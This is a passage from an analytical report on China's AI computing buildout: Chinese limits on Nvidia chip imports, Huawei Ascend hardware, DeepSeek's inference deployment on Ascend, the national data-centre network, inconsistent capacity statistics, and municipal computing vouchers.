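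AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kessler said that almost none had arrived by mid-July. If Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion in the following quarter covered the whole stock, the price would be only $4,000 a chip. At a more realistic $30,000, those sales would cover about 80,000 chips. Either Nvidia has yet to record most of the sales or the stock is much smaller than reported.

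Officials can also loosen the limits when companies run short of computing power. In September 2026, Chinese companies were struggling to find enough of it to run their chatbots and agents. MIIT signalled that month that it might let some companies buy a new Nvidia chip for high-end professional computers, according to Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*.

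Some local governments make domestic chips cheaper to run. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that provinces with many data centres, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, had cut electricity bills by up to half for operators using Chinese chips. Operators using Nvidia chips did not qualify. The discount helps offset the higher power use of Chinese systems, which generally need more electricity for the same work. If a domestic system uses 40 percent more power at half price, its electricity bill is 70 percent of an Nvidia system's (1.4 × 0.5). With a 50 percent discount, the domestic system's bill is no higher than the Nvidia system's unless it uses more than twice as much power. The discount does not reduce the price of the chips or the time engineers need to adapt software to them.

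### Why changing chips is expensive

Huawei's September 2025 roadmap and Nvidia's data sheets give a rough comparison of single chips, with calculations counted at 8-bit precision:

| Chip | Calculations per second | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1 quadrillion | 128 GB | 1.6 TB per second |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 quadrillion | 144 GB | 4 TB per second |
| Nvidia H200 | 2 quadrillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |
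| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 quadrillion | 288 GB | 8 TB per second |

Memory speed can matter as much as processing power. To produce each token, a small unit of text, a chip must read a large part of the model's parameters from memory, so slow memory leaves the processor idle. The 950DT has faster memory than the 950PR and is therefore much better at producing long answers, even though both have the same nominal processing power.

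Huawei's figures are also targets, and only a fraction of its processors and memory stacks meet them, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026). Huawei sorts both into grades, then pairs weaker processors with weaker memory and sells them as separate versions. Nvidia grades only the processors. Grading both lets Huawei use parts it would otherwise scrap, but a customer may end up with several kinds of "950PR" that need different settings.

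These faults arise during manufacturing. Without EUV machines, Chinese manufacturers must print the finest layers in several passes with older equipment, and each pass can introduce a misalignment or defect. This lowers the yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 60 chips, a yield of 30 percent gives 18 usable ones, half as many as a yield of 60 percent, for about the same cost. Chan considers manufacturing capacity the main near-term bottleneck. SMIC, Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

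Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, and its domestic rival Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators. Huawei makes up for weak individual chips by joining many of them into one system. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips, and the newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD is larger. These systems are powerful but use more electricity than comparable American ones. They also need fast, reliable links, because chips working on the same model constantly exchange results and a single slow connection can delay the rest.

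Nvidia's software is harder to replace than chip specifications suggest. AI developers have spent years writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving a program to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, may need only small changes to the top-level code. But the program also relies on kernels, short routines that multiply matrices or move data, which engineers tune closely to one chip. A kernel that is fast on Nvidia hardware may run badly on Huawei's Ascend chips or fail. This is one reason some installed chips sit idle.

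Shan and Patel tested how much such details matter by giving a 950PR increasing numbers of small tasks that each read data from memory. Each read took 182 nanoseconds with 56 tasks and 391 with 64. The chip has 56 cores of the relevant type, so the last eight tasks probably had to wait for a second round. An engineer who divides work into 64 pieces because that suits an Nvidia chip would lose half the speed on the 950PR without seeing any error.

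Huawei has tried to make switching easier by moving the 950PR's design closer to CUDA. Engineers can also write kernels in a language such as TileLang, whose compiler turns the same code into instructions for different chips. This makes switching chips less work, although someone still has to build and tune the compiler for each one.

### DeepSeek's experience

DeepSeek is the best test of these chips because it has a leading model and engineers unusually good at programming hardware. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged the company to use Ascend chips after the success of R1. In its first known attempt to train on them, DeepSeek could not complete a successful run for its next model, even with Huawei engineers on site. It returned to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The report relied on unnamed sources and gave slow data labelling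 as another cause of the model's delay, so the chips may explain only part of it.

Training makes heavier demands on hardware than inference does. Thousands of chips may work on one model for weeks, combining their results after every step. One faulty chip or link can stop the whole run, and small numerical errors can build up until the model stops improving. For inference, an operator can divide the chips into small groups that serve different users. If one group fails, the operator restarts it and sends its requests to the others.

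DeepSeek has since put a lot of work into Ascend for its V4 series. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its main software libraries, including DeepGEMM for multiplying matrices, DeepEP for moving data between chips, and FlashMLA for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. A person close to the company said that cooperation with Ascend and other domestic chips was one of its priorities for the year, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026).

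On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported. The company said the chips were already handling large-scale user traffic. It described their speed and running costs as among the best in the world, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*.

凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives operating figures for a system of 950DT chips. Requests averaged 98,440 tokens. Half of them began to receive an answer within 277 milliseconds, and each answer arrived at about 138 tokens a second. These are good results for users, but they depend heavily on caching. When a user continues a long conversation, the system can reuse its earlier work on the text and process only what is new. DeepSeek found 97.2 percent of input tokens in its cache, so an average request contained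 only about 2,750 new tokens, roughly a tenth of a second's work for one fully loaded card.

Caching also explains the most impressive number in the announcement, an input rate of 929,600 tokens a second per card. Without the cached tokens, the rate is 26,030. Any chip would benefit from so many repeated requests, and it is not possible to tell from these figures which chip is cheaper without Nvidia results for the same traffic. DeepSeek also did not say what share of its traffic runs on Ascend. Still, the announcement is much stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because the figures come from serving real users.

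DeepSeek estimated that each card brings in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. The provincial power discounts are small by comparison. Even if a card and its share of the cooling used 2 kilowatts, the electricity would cost 1 yuan an hour at an assumed price of 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Halving that would save 0.5 yuan, less than half a percent of revenue. The discount matters more to an operator with old chips and few customers, which earns much less from each card.

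This evidence does not show whether DeepSeek can now train a frontier model on Ascend chips. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They also note that Huawei has its own Pangu models but no frontier laboratory to prove its chips. DeepSeek's inference service is part of that proof, and successfully training its next leading model on Ascend chips would complete it.

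### What the purchase limits cost and what they buy

Keeping Nvidia chips out immediately reduces the computing power available to China. If 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, they could perform about 1,200 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision, compared with about 750 for Huawei's entire planned 2026 output of 950PR chips. If the stock is nearer the 80,000 chips that Nvidia's revenue suggests, the loss is no more than 160 EFLOPS, which is serious for a few laboratories but much less so for the country. Companies want more chips than they can get. According to *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026), the business magazine *Caijing* called restricted access to advanced processors the most critical cost burden for China's AI data centres. American controls cause much of that shortage, but Beijing's import limits add to it.

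How much limits on Nvidia chips help Huawei depends on what is holding Huawei back. If it lacked customers, the limits would bring orders and money for expansion. But if Chan is right that manufacturing is the bottleneck, Huawei may already be able to sell nearly every chip it makes. Blocking the purchase of an H200 would then leave a laboratory with less computing power without increasing this year's supply of Ascend chips. The limits could still increase output later, because manufacturers are more willing to build factories when they expect Chinese customers to keep buying domestic chips even if Nvidia returns.

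Huawei also gains expert users, who may matter more to it than the orders. Kai-Fu Lee has described how Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice. The engineers had found a bottleneck in how Nvidia's chips moved data and suggested changes to the design. Some of that expertise is now going into Huawei's Ascend chips, and because DeepSeek publishes its code, other Chinese companies can use it. A laboratory with all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have had little reason to do this work.

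Beijing's rules were probably not needed to bring this about, though. Shan and Patel attribute the partnership to DeepSeek's inability to buy enough computing power, and American controls alone might have produced the same result. Officials also encouraged DeepSeek to train on Ascend before the chips and software were ready. The training failed in 2025, and DeepSeek apparently lost months of work on its most important model. Using Ascend for inference first would have given Huawei much of the same feedback at less risk and left more Nvidia chips free for training.

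Supporters of substitution can point to November 2026, when Nvidia's shipments stopped and the US government restricted rentals abroad within days of each other. A company relying on either would have had to change its plans immediately. However, chips already installed in China keep working after exports stop, so the risk of a cut-off is also a reason to import as many as possible while sales are legal. The argument for refusing them is that companies with large stocks of Nvidia chips would delay switching to domestic ones.

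Two large customers, Tencent and Alibaba, plan to switch from Nvidia to local chips in 2027 because of the American restrictions, according to CNN Indonesia's *Alibaba hingga ByteDance Pindah ke Chip Lokal Usai Pembatasan AS* (2026). If they do, they will compete with DeepSeek and other buyers for the output of the same few factories.

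## Building the national computing network

AI chips need buildings, electricity and fast connections to users. Most of China's users are in the crowded east, while the west has more spare land, wind and sunshine. In February 2022 the government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme to serve eastern users from data centres placed in western regions with cheap power. It is now the core of the national computing network, the state programme to link data centres across China so that companies can send work to spare capacity.

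### Eight hubs and ten clusters

In the 2000s the state launched national projects to carry water from south to north, and gas and electricity from west to east. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defence research centre, treats the computing programme as the fourth such transfer. The NDRC first set out the idea in March 2020, and Gansu began a pilot that September. The National Data Administration has coordinated much of the work since 2023, alongside special teams in each region.

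The programme has eight hubs, regions that coordinate and distribute computing work, and ten clusters, the places within them where companies put the data centres. Four hubs serve large populations: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, mainly offer space and power. Hanso compiled their reported capacity and targets:

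| Hub | Clusters | Reported in 2024 (EFLOPS) | Target (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 22.8 | 50 by 2025 |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | No total | Wuhu: 45 by 2027 |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | 50.6 | 38 by 2025, without Shaoguan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Sichuan: 15; Chongqing: 3 | Sichuan: 40 by 2027; Chongqing: 35 by 2026 |
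| Guizhou | Gui'an | 55 | 150 by 2025 |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 50.6 | 79 by 2025 |
| Gansu | Qingyang | 50 | 100 by 2025 |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31 | Zhongwei: 800 by 2027 |

The local figures for 2024 add up to about 278 EFLOPS, even without the Yangtze River Delta or the cities of Beijing and Shenzhen. That is more than the 268 EFLOPS officials reported for the whole country that September. The local figures almost certainly use different measures. Zhangjiakou's is for 32-bit calculations, Ningxia's is for 16-bit ones, and most of the others have no stated precision. Hanso also doubts that Zhongwei can reach its target.

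### Which work can move west

Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a request sent to a data centre 2,000 kilometres to the west spends at least 20 milliseconds travelling there and back. That delay is too long for some uses. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) lists factory control, high-frequency trading, cloud gaming and vehicles that coordinate with roadside sensors among those that need computing power nearby. It limits delay to 1 millisecond between important facilities in the same urban area and 5 milliseconds within a hub.

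The state news site Huanqiu puts the delay between the eight hubs at about 20 milliseconds, and the delay from Chengdu-Chongqing, the fastest hub, to the others at 12.4 milliseconds. A chatbot user would hardly notice an extra 20 milliseconds, since DeepSeek's Ascend system typically needs about a quarter of a second to begin an answer. Sending text also takes little bandwidth, since even a request of 100,000 tokens is less than a megabyte.

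Distance from users matters even less for training, because nobody is waiting for an immediate reply. But the chips training a single model constantly exchange results, so a laboratory cannot easily split the work between 5,000 chips in Guizhou and another 5,000 in Gansu. The national network can place thousands of separate jobs, which helps adoption, but it does not let scattered data centres train a frontier model together. The size of the largest single sites therefore matters more for frontier training than the national total of computing power.

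Some inference and data processing is also expensive to move. Hanso reports that a private line carrying one gigabit a second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, and that this can be 75 percent of the total cost of a computing task. At full speed, the line takes more than nine days to carry 100 terabytes. A company with a large video archive in Shanghai could easily spend more on the connection than it saves by using cheaper western electricity. Some routes are also indirect. Data from Qingyang, in eastern Gansu, goes west to Lanzhou and then south-east to Xi'an before reaching the coast.

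Electricity costs very little compared with the revenue from a busy AI chip, as DeepSeek's figures showed. Cheap power matters more for work such as storing old files, and many western data centres ended up doing mainly that. For AI, the west's bigger advantage is that a developer can get a lot of power in one place.

### Who built the data centres

After ChatGPT appeared, the programme turned into a construction boom. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. By the end of September 2026, China had only 52 AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 chips each, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026), so most of the announced projects must have been smaller, unfinished or intended for other work.

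China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, the three state-owned telecoms carriers, were among the largest investors in the hubs. They already ran much of the country's fibre and many of its data centres. State banks put their own computing centres in Guizhou and Horinger. Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance also invested, and Amazon's cloud business has a site in Ningxia. By June 2024 direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan, and the head of the National Data Administration said this had brought in more than 200 billion yuan in total.

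Not all these investors knew much about computing. After the property market collapsed, some real estate investors saw data centres as a new place to put their money. Local officials wanted projects and subsidies. Hanso cites a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who complained that some local governments had rushed to build without a clear plan for using the capacity. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found a customer and installed the equipment.

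Private companies now account for much of the market. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centres belonging to over 60 operators. The state carriers held most of the market in the 2010s and now own a third of national capacity. ByteDance occupies about a fifth and rents nearly all of it, so its orders determine what many private landlords build. The government chose the hubs and attracted the first wave of investment, but a large share of recent construction follows the needs of a few internet companies.

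### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a much larger state plan, to spend around 2 trillion yuan over five years on linked data centres. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would run most of them. Most of the money would come from state investment funds and government debt, including special bonds with terms of more than ten years. Bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. The total excluded spending by Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies on their own data centres.

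At least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. The effect of that rule would depend on how officials measure it. A data centre with 80 Huawei 950PR chips and 20 Nvidia H200s would be 80 percent domestic by number of chips, but it would get about a third of its computing power from Nvidia, because the H200 performs about twice as many 8-bit calculations a second. The domestic share by value would be different again.

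The 80 percent rule also looks looser than one already in force. Reuters reported in 2025 that new data centres with any state funding may use only domestic AI chips (Reuters, 2026). Both rules could apply if the 80 percent covers servers, memory and network equipment as well as chips, or if the network includes private sites that already use Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's sources did not clarify this, and they said the whole plan was in early discussions.

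Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traced the 2 trillion yuan figure to January 2025, when the NDRC, the National Data Administration and MIIT issued guidelines on data infrastructure. Officials said at the launch that the work would attract about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. They were forecasting total investment, whereas Bloomberg described a spending plan with named operators and sources of finance.

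As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have formally adopted that plan, though it has adopted the broader goal. In April the leadership placed computing among six national infrastructure networks, with water, power grids, telecoms, urban pipelines and logistics, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Nine days after Bloomberg's report, an NDRC spokesperson said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, according to Zhang's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). The state carriers could still take a leading part, since they charge customers like any other company, but the statement does not confirm that 2 trillion yuan of mostly public money will be spent.

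There is also little sign that officials have brought the project forward to 2028. Bloomberg gave that year as the goal for connecting scattered data centres, with spending to continue for five years, but older plans had the same date. In January 2025 the National Data Administration expected data infrastructure to reach large and medium-sized cities by 2028 and the main construction to finish in 2029. An official action plan on linking computing power also sets 2028 as the target for connecting public computing resources nationwide under common standards.

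MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications industry, published in September 2026, sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing power by 2030. TechNode reported in *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) that the plan includes clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators and some of 100,000 or more. The ministry expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure over the five years, but that total covers the whole communications sector and is not evidence that the 2 trillion yuan plan has gone ahead.

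Capacity was 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. Growth of only about 37 percent a year would be enough to reach the target of 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030. Liu Wenqiang, vice president of a research centre that helped organise the 2026 World Computing Conference, expects inference to account for 85 percent of AI computing in 2030, according to Xinhua.

James (2026) warned in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that limited domestic chip output could delay the network. To meet the 2030 target, China must add an average of about 1,700 EFLOPS a year. Huawei's planned 2026 output of 950PR chips would provide 750 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision, or roughly 375 at 16-bit. If the target uses 16-bit precision and 80 percent of the additions are domestic, Chinese factories would need to supply about 3.6 times that 950PR output every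 year. Other Chinese designers will contribute, and manufacturers hope to raise advanced chip output fivefold within one or two years, so the target seems reachable if that expansion succeeds.

### What the national totals measure

Chinese officials gave at least five totals for AI computing capacity in less than a year:

| Date | AI capacity (EFLOPS) | Average monthly increase since the previous figure |
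|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | 1,590 | |
| End of March 2026 | 1,880 | 97 |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 102 |
| End of July 2026 | Over 2,450 | At least 265 |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | At most 71 |

CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) attributes the first figure to the National Data Administration. The June figure came from MIIT and the July figure from the NDRC. The *South China Morning Post* reported both in September, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). The NDRC may count facilities that MIIT leaves out, or count them earlier. This is a simpler explanation than China building more than twice as fast in July and then slowing down sharply, which probably did not happen.

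Older figures are even harder to compare with these. MIIT's 2023 action plan aimed for 300 EFLOPS by 2025 across ordinary data centres, AI computing and supercomputers, with AI supplying 35 percent, or 105 EFLOPS. By the end of 2025 China reported 1,590 EFLOPS of AI computing alone, 15 times as much. Capacity did grow, but a change of precision could explain a large part of the difference. The 2023 plan did not specify a precision, though Hanso says the 300 EFLOPS target referred to 32-bit calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 67 trillion standard 32-bit calculations a second and about 990 trillion 16-bit ones, so counting the same chips at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision could raise the total nearly 15 times.

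The H100 also gives a rough sense of scale for the current totals. One chip performs about 0.99 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, and an EFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS, so the July total of 2,450 EFLOPS equals 2,450,000 ÷ 0.99, or about 2.5 million H100s. The chip is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so the same total would equal only about 1.2 million. Both conversions use "dense" performance. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high for models in which half the values are zero, and if Chinese officials used such figures, both estimates would halve.

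The 2,450 EFLOPS figure is very unlikely to be 32-bit, since it would then equal more than 36 million H100s at the chip's standard 32-bit speed. It is most plausibly 16-bit, or a mixture of precisions from different operators. Even then, the totals measure theoretical maximum speed, not how many chips are switched on, how well they work together or how many are modern enough for frontier work.

Adding up regional totals could also count shared servers twice. Chongqing's implementation plan of June 2026 aims for 100 EFLOPS of "schedulable" AI computing power by 2027 and supports a computing base in Xinjiang for the city to draw on. Chongqing might count the base's servers because it can use them, while Xinjiang might count them because they are on its land. MIIT says it can now monitor computing capacity nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026),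 which should make such errors easier to find.

### How China compares with the United States

Measuring data centres by electrical capacity avoids the problem of numerical precision. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. The Chinese figure excludes about 20 gigawatts of projects with completion dates and another 30 that companies have only announced. Earlier published estimates for China differed by a factor of 15, so this count of individual buildings is an improvement.

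These totals cover all data centres, including those that run websites and process bank payments. AI may use a fairly small part of the Chinese total. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 2.5 million of them would draw about 3.5 gigawatts, roughly 15 percent of China's 24 gigawatts. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, so the true share is probably higher. For the same reason, a gigawatt devoted to AI would supply less computing power in China than in the United States.

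The gap between single sites can be much wider than the gap between national totals. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The main obstacle was chips rather than energy. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same electricity. Horinger can serve a great many chatbot users, but a laboratory that needs the largest possible training run would be at a serious disadvantage there.

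Chinese companies also use computing power that is not included in these comparisons. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that large Chinese internet companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud companies. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access now threatens both the leasing and the renting, and would make the size of sites inside China more important.

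The gap in spending is proportionally even larger than the gap in electrical capacity. China's two trillion yuan over five years is about $60 billion a year. Trivium China compares this with the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies plan to invest in 2026, and calls the Chinese number "peanuts". Lower building costs in China and differences in what the two totals cover do not fully explain a gap of more than twelve to one.

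The plan also looks small beside Chinese private investment. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $80 billion at an annual rate. All three reported negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash than their businesses brought in. ByteDance probably spends more than any of them. The state's rules on chip imports may affect how much computing power China has more than this plan does.

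In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Ma (2026), the director of the research centre Carnegie China, suggests that private spending stayed low for so long partly because technology companies could rely on state-backed data centres instead of building their own. If so, some public construction replaced private construction and added less to the national total than it seems. But a shortage of good chips would also have kept spending down, because companies would have had little reason to build data centres they could not fill. The jump in private investment in 2026 fits either explanation.

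### Grids, land and building speed

China's clearest advantage is in construction. Its companies routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues, who attribute this to plentiful power and labour and the absence of public protest. Local governments control the supply of building land, so a city that wants a data centre can offer a site directly. State-owned companies run the grid, and planners can tell them to build lines to a new cluster before its customers arrive.

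These grid companies spent 24 percent more than planned under the last five-year plan, and intend to raise spending by another 40 percent, to more than 5 trillion yuan, between 2026 and 2030. This money is for the entire national grid, from city substations to long-distance lines. Bloomberg also mentioned 5 trillion yuan, but as the possible cost of the computing network, including the power systems connected to it. The two sums may overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake.

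Government control only partly explains the speed of construction. Chinese builders assemble data centres from prefabricated modules. Tencent had reached its third generation of this method by 2014, and American companies are only now adopting it widely. Private landlords working for ByteDance also have strong commercial reasons to finish early. But cutting construction from 12 months to nine would not help a Chinese laboratory much if it were still short of chips.

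Beijing also wants data centres in the west because wind and solar farms there often produce more electricity than the grid can use, and operators have to switch some of them off. The 2026 five-year plan for energy treats computing as a source of demand that can absorb the surplus, partly through direct lines from wind and solar farms to data centres. Ma points out that the largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where this waste is among the worst. Using the electricity at home could also reduce China's dependence on solar panel exports, which have angered its trading partners.

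Solar power only partly suits AI data centres, because servers also run at night. If solar panels average 20 percent of their maximum output, a data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts would need 500 megawatts of panels, plus enough batteries to last until morning. Most operators will probably rely on the grid for part of the day, and coal still generates about 61 percent of China's electricity. The energy plan also depends on finding customers for the computing, because an underused data centre uses much less surplus power.

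## Who gets the computing power, and why some of it sits idle

Companies get most of China's computing power by buying or leasing it. A large internet company typically leases space and electricity in a data centre and installs its own servers. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity and gets nearly all of it this way. Everlyn and colleagues report that GDS and VNET, the two Chinese data-centre landlords listed in the United States, signed wholesale orders for 1.3 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, about 5 percent of the country's existing capacity. But they won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and 2026, so less visible landlords house most of the growth.

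Smaller companies rent servers or pay by the token to use a finished model. Xie Rendong, a deputy general manager at Tencent's financial cloud business, put rented computing power at 5 percent of total supply and expected it to reach 30 percent within three years, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Rental customers can come last when chips are short. In 2024, two employees of Alibaba's cloud business said the business had given most of its advanced chips to other parts of the group, according to OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*.

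The state plays a mostly secondary role in this market. Its telecoms carriers hold a third of national capacity, but they rent out much of it on commercial terms. Cities and provinces also run platforms that match owners of computing power with users, and many offer vouchers that repay part of the rent.

### Public scheduling platforms

A scheduling platform lists computing power from many owners. Analysts at GF Securities, whom Huanqiu cited in April 2026, describe two business models. A "computing bank" takes in owners' spare capacity and lends it to other users when they need it, while a "computing supermarket" works like an online shop. They also warned that adding supply does not by itself improve the match with demand.

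Shanghai invited owners to join two such platforms in 2026, one for the city and one for the Yangtze River Delta. The city's data bureau requires suppliers to report the type and amount of their capacity and to offer users in Shanghai a stable service, normally for at least a year (*关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, 2026).

By February 2026, Shanghai's scheduling platform managed nearly 20,000 of the city's more than 120,000 petaFLOPS, or about a sixth, according to 中国证券报's *上海智算产业向高质量要生产力* (2026). Customers may find a much smaller share of their computing through the platform, because owners can list chips there and still sell most of the chips' time directly.

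### A voucher from application to repayment

After a meeting in December 2023, the NDRC issued guidance encouraging computing vouchers. *From Vouchers to Visas*, a study by the American foreign policy institute FPRI, puts a typical voucher at $140,000 to $200,000, although Zhejiang has offered as much as 8 million yuan. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers in July 2025.

Suppose a Shanghai start-up rents 16 servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, for three months at 96,000 yuan per server per month. It must pay the full 4.6 million yuan before it can claim a subsidy under the city's application notice, 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). It must also use the chips to develop or apply AI models or agents, and rent them from an unrelated company. Spending on storage, networking and security services does not count toward the claim.

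The start-up also has to prove that it used the chips. It submits a list of jobs, with the chip model, number of chips, and start and end times to the second for each job. In the city's template, an example customer rented 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, and used 10,190, about 88 percent. An accounting firm checks the contracts, invoices and bank payments.

The start-up can then apply by itself, or its provider can apply through the city's platform. Shanghai planned four application rounds for 2026, the first from 8 to 27 May. District officials check the file and send their opinion to the city within a week of the deadline. Applicants bring their electronic logs to the review so officials can pick jobs and check them on the spot. If the city approves the full 30 percent, the start-up gets back about 1.4 million yuan.

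Shanghai's original measures, *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), set the city's subsidy for computing power at up to 30 percent, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) gives the same figure in English. An ordinary applicant should expect no more than that. The city and a district together can pay up to 100 percent for at most a year, with priority for young and small companies. The 2026 notice includes a template letter in which the operator of a start-up park fills in the rate it recommends for a tenant. Press reports have given a much higher rate than 30 percent, and Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* put it at up to 80 percent. That figure is not in the original measures, but it may have come from a combined city and district award.

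Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the capital, also pays up to 30 percent, but repayment can be slow. Companies could claim for chips they used between January and June 2026 only from 31 August to 20 September, according to 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026). A company that paid its rent in January had to wait seven months to apply. Officials, outside experts and an auditor then review the claim, and the zone publishes a list of successful applicants before it pays.

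Shenzhen spares the user this wait. Yicai Global reported that the city would issue up to 500 million yuan of "training vouchers" a year. A company submits its rental contract and receives a voucher, under the terms in 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025). It then uses the voucher to pay part of the provider's bill. The provider delivers the service and then redeems the voucher with the city, as 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026) sets out. The provider waits for the money instead, which a large data-centre operator can usually manage more easily than a start-up can.

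Since July 2026 E-Town has offered "model vouchers", an even faster subsidy for using finished models rather than training new ones. Companies buy access to a model through a platform run by JD Cloud, which deducts the subsidy as they use the model. An automatic check of the company's credit record replaces the paper file. Beijing E-Town (2026) put the maximum subsidy at 65 percent.

| Programme | Budget | Maximum share of cost | Main limits |
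|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai computing vouchers | 600 million yuan | 30 percent from the city; up to 100 percent with district money | Combined rate for one year at most |
| Shenzhen training vouchers | 500 million yuan a year | 50 percent; 60 percent for companies under a year old | Yearly rent of at least 500,000 yuan; 10 million yuan per user |
| E-Town computing vouchers | 100 million yuan a year | 30 percent | 20 million yuan per company a year |
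| E-Town model vouchers | | 65 percent | Purchases through the zone's platform |

Some programmes are for companies with large computing budgets. Beijing's application instructions, *算力券补贴申报说明* (2025), required a company training a large model to have a project with at least 80 million yuan of computing costs to get the city's vouchers in 2025. The minimum for general-purpose agents was 20 million yuan. Yicai Global (2026) reported that Shanghai added another subsidy in July 2026, of up to 40 million yuan, for companies that rent computing power to develop industrial AI.

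Even the larger awards do little for frontier training. E-Town pays 30 percent of a company's rent up to a cap of 20 million yuan, which is reached at 66.7 million yuan in rent. That much rent covers about 460 H100s for a year at the price above. FPRI similarly concludes that vouchers can support small specialised models or a start-up's inference, but not the training of large general models.

### When a computing subsidy is worth its cost

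Cheaper computing can help customers and still be a poor use of public money. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) uses a mathematical model to find out when the benefit exceeds the cost. There, one company owns a large AI model, and two competing firms pay it to fine-tune that model (train it further on their own data), then sell the resulting products to consumers. More data makes a better product, but the owner's computing costs rise with the square of the amount of data, so doubling the data quadruples the cost.

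The government pays a share of those computing costs. The owner then charges less for fine-tuning, the firms use more data, and consumers get better products. Qian and colleagues measure the benefit as the rise in consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. They call the subsidy cost-effective if that rise is larger than the government's spending.

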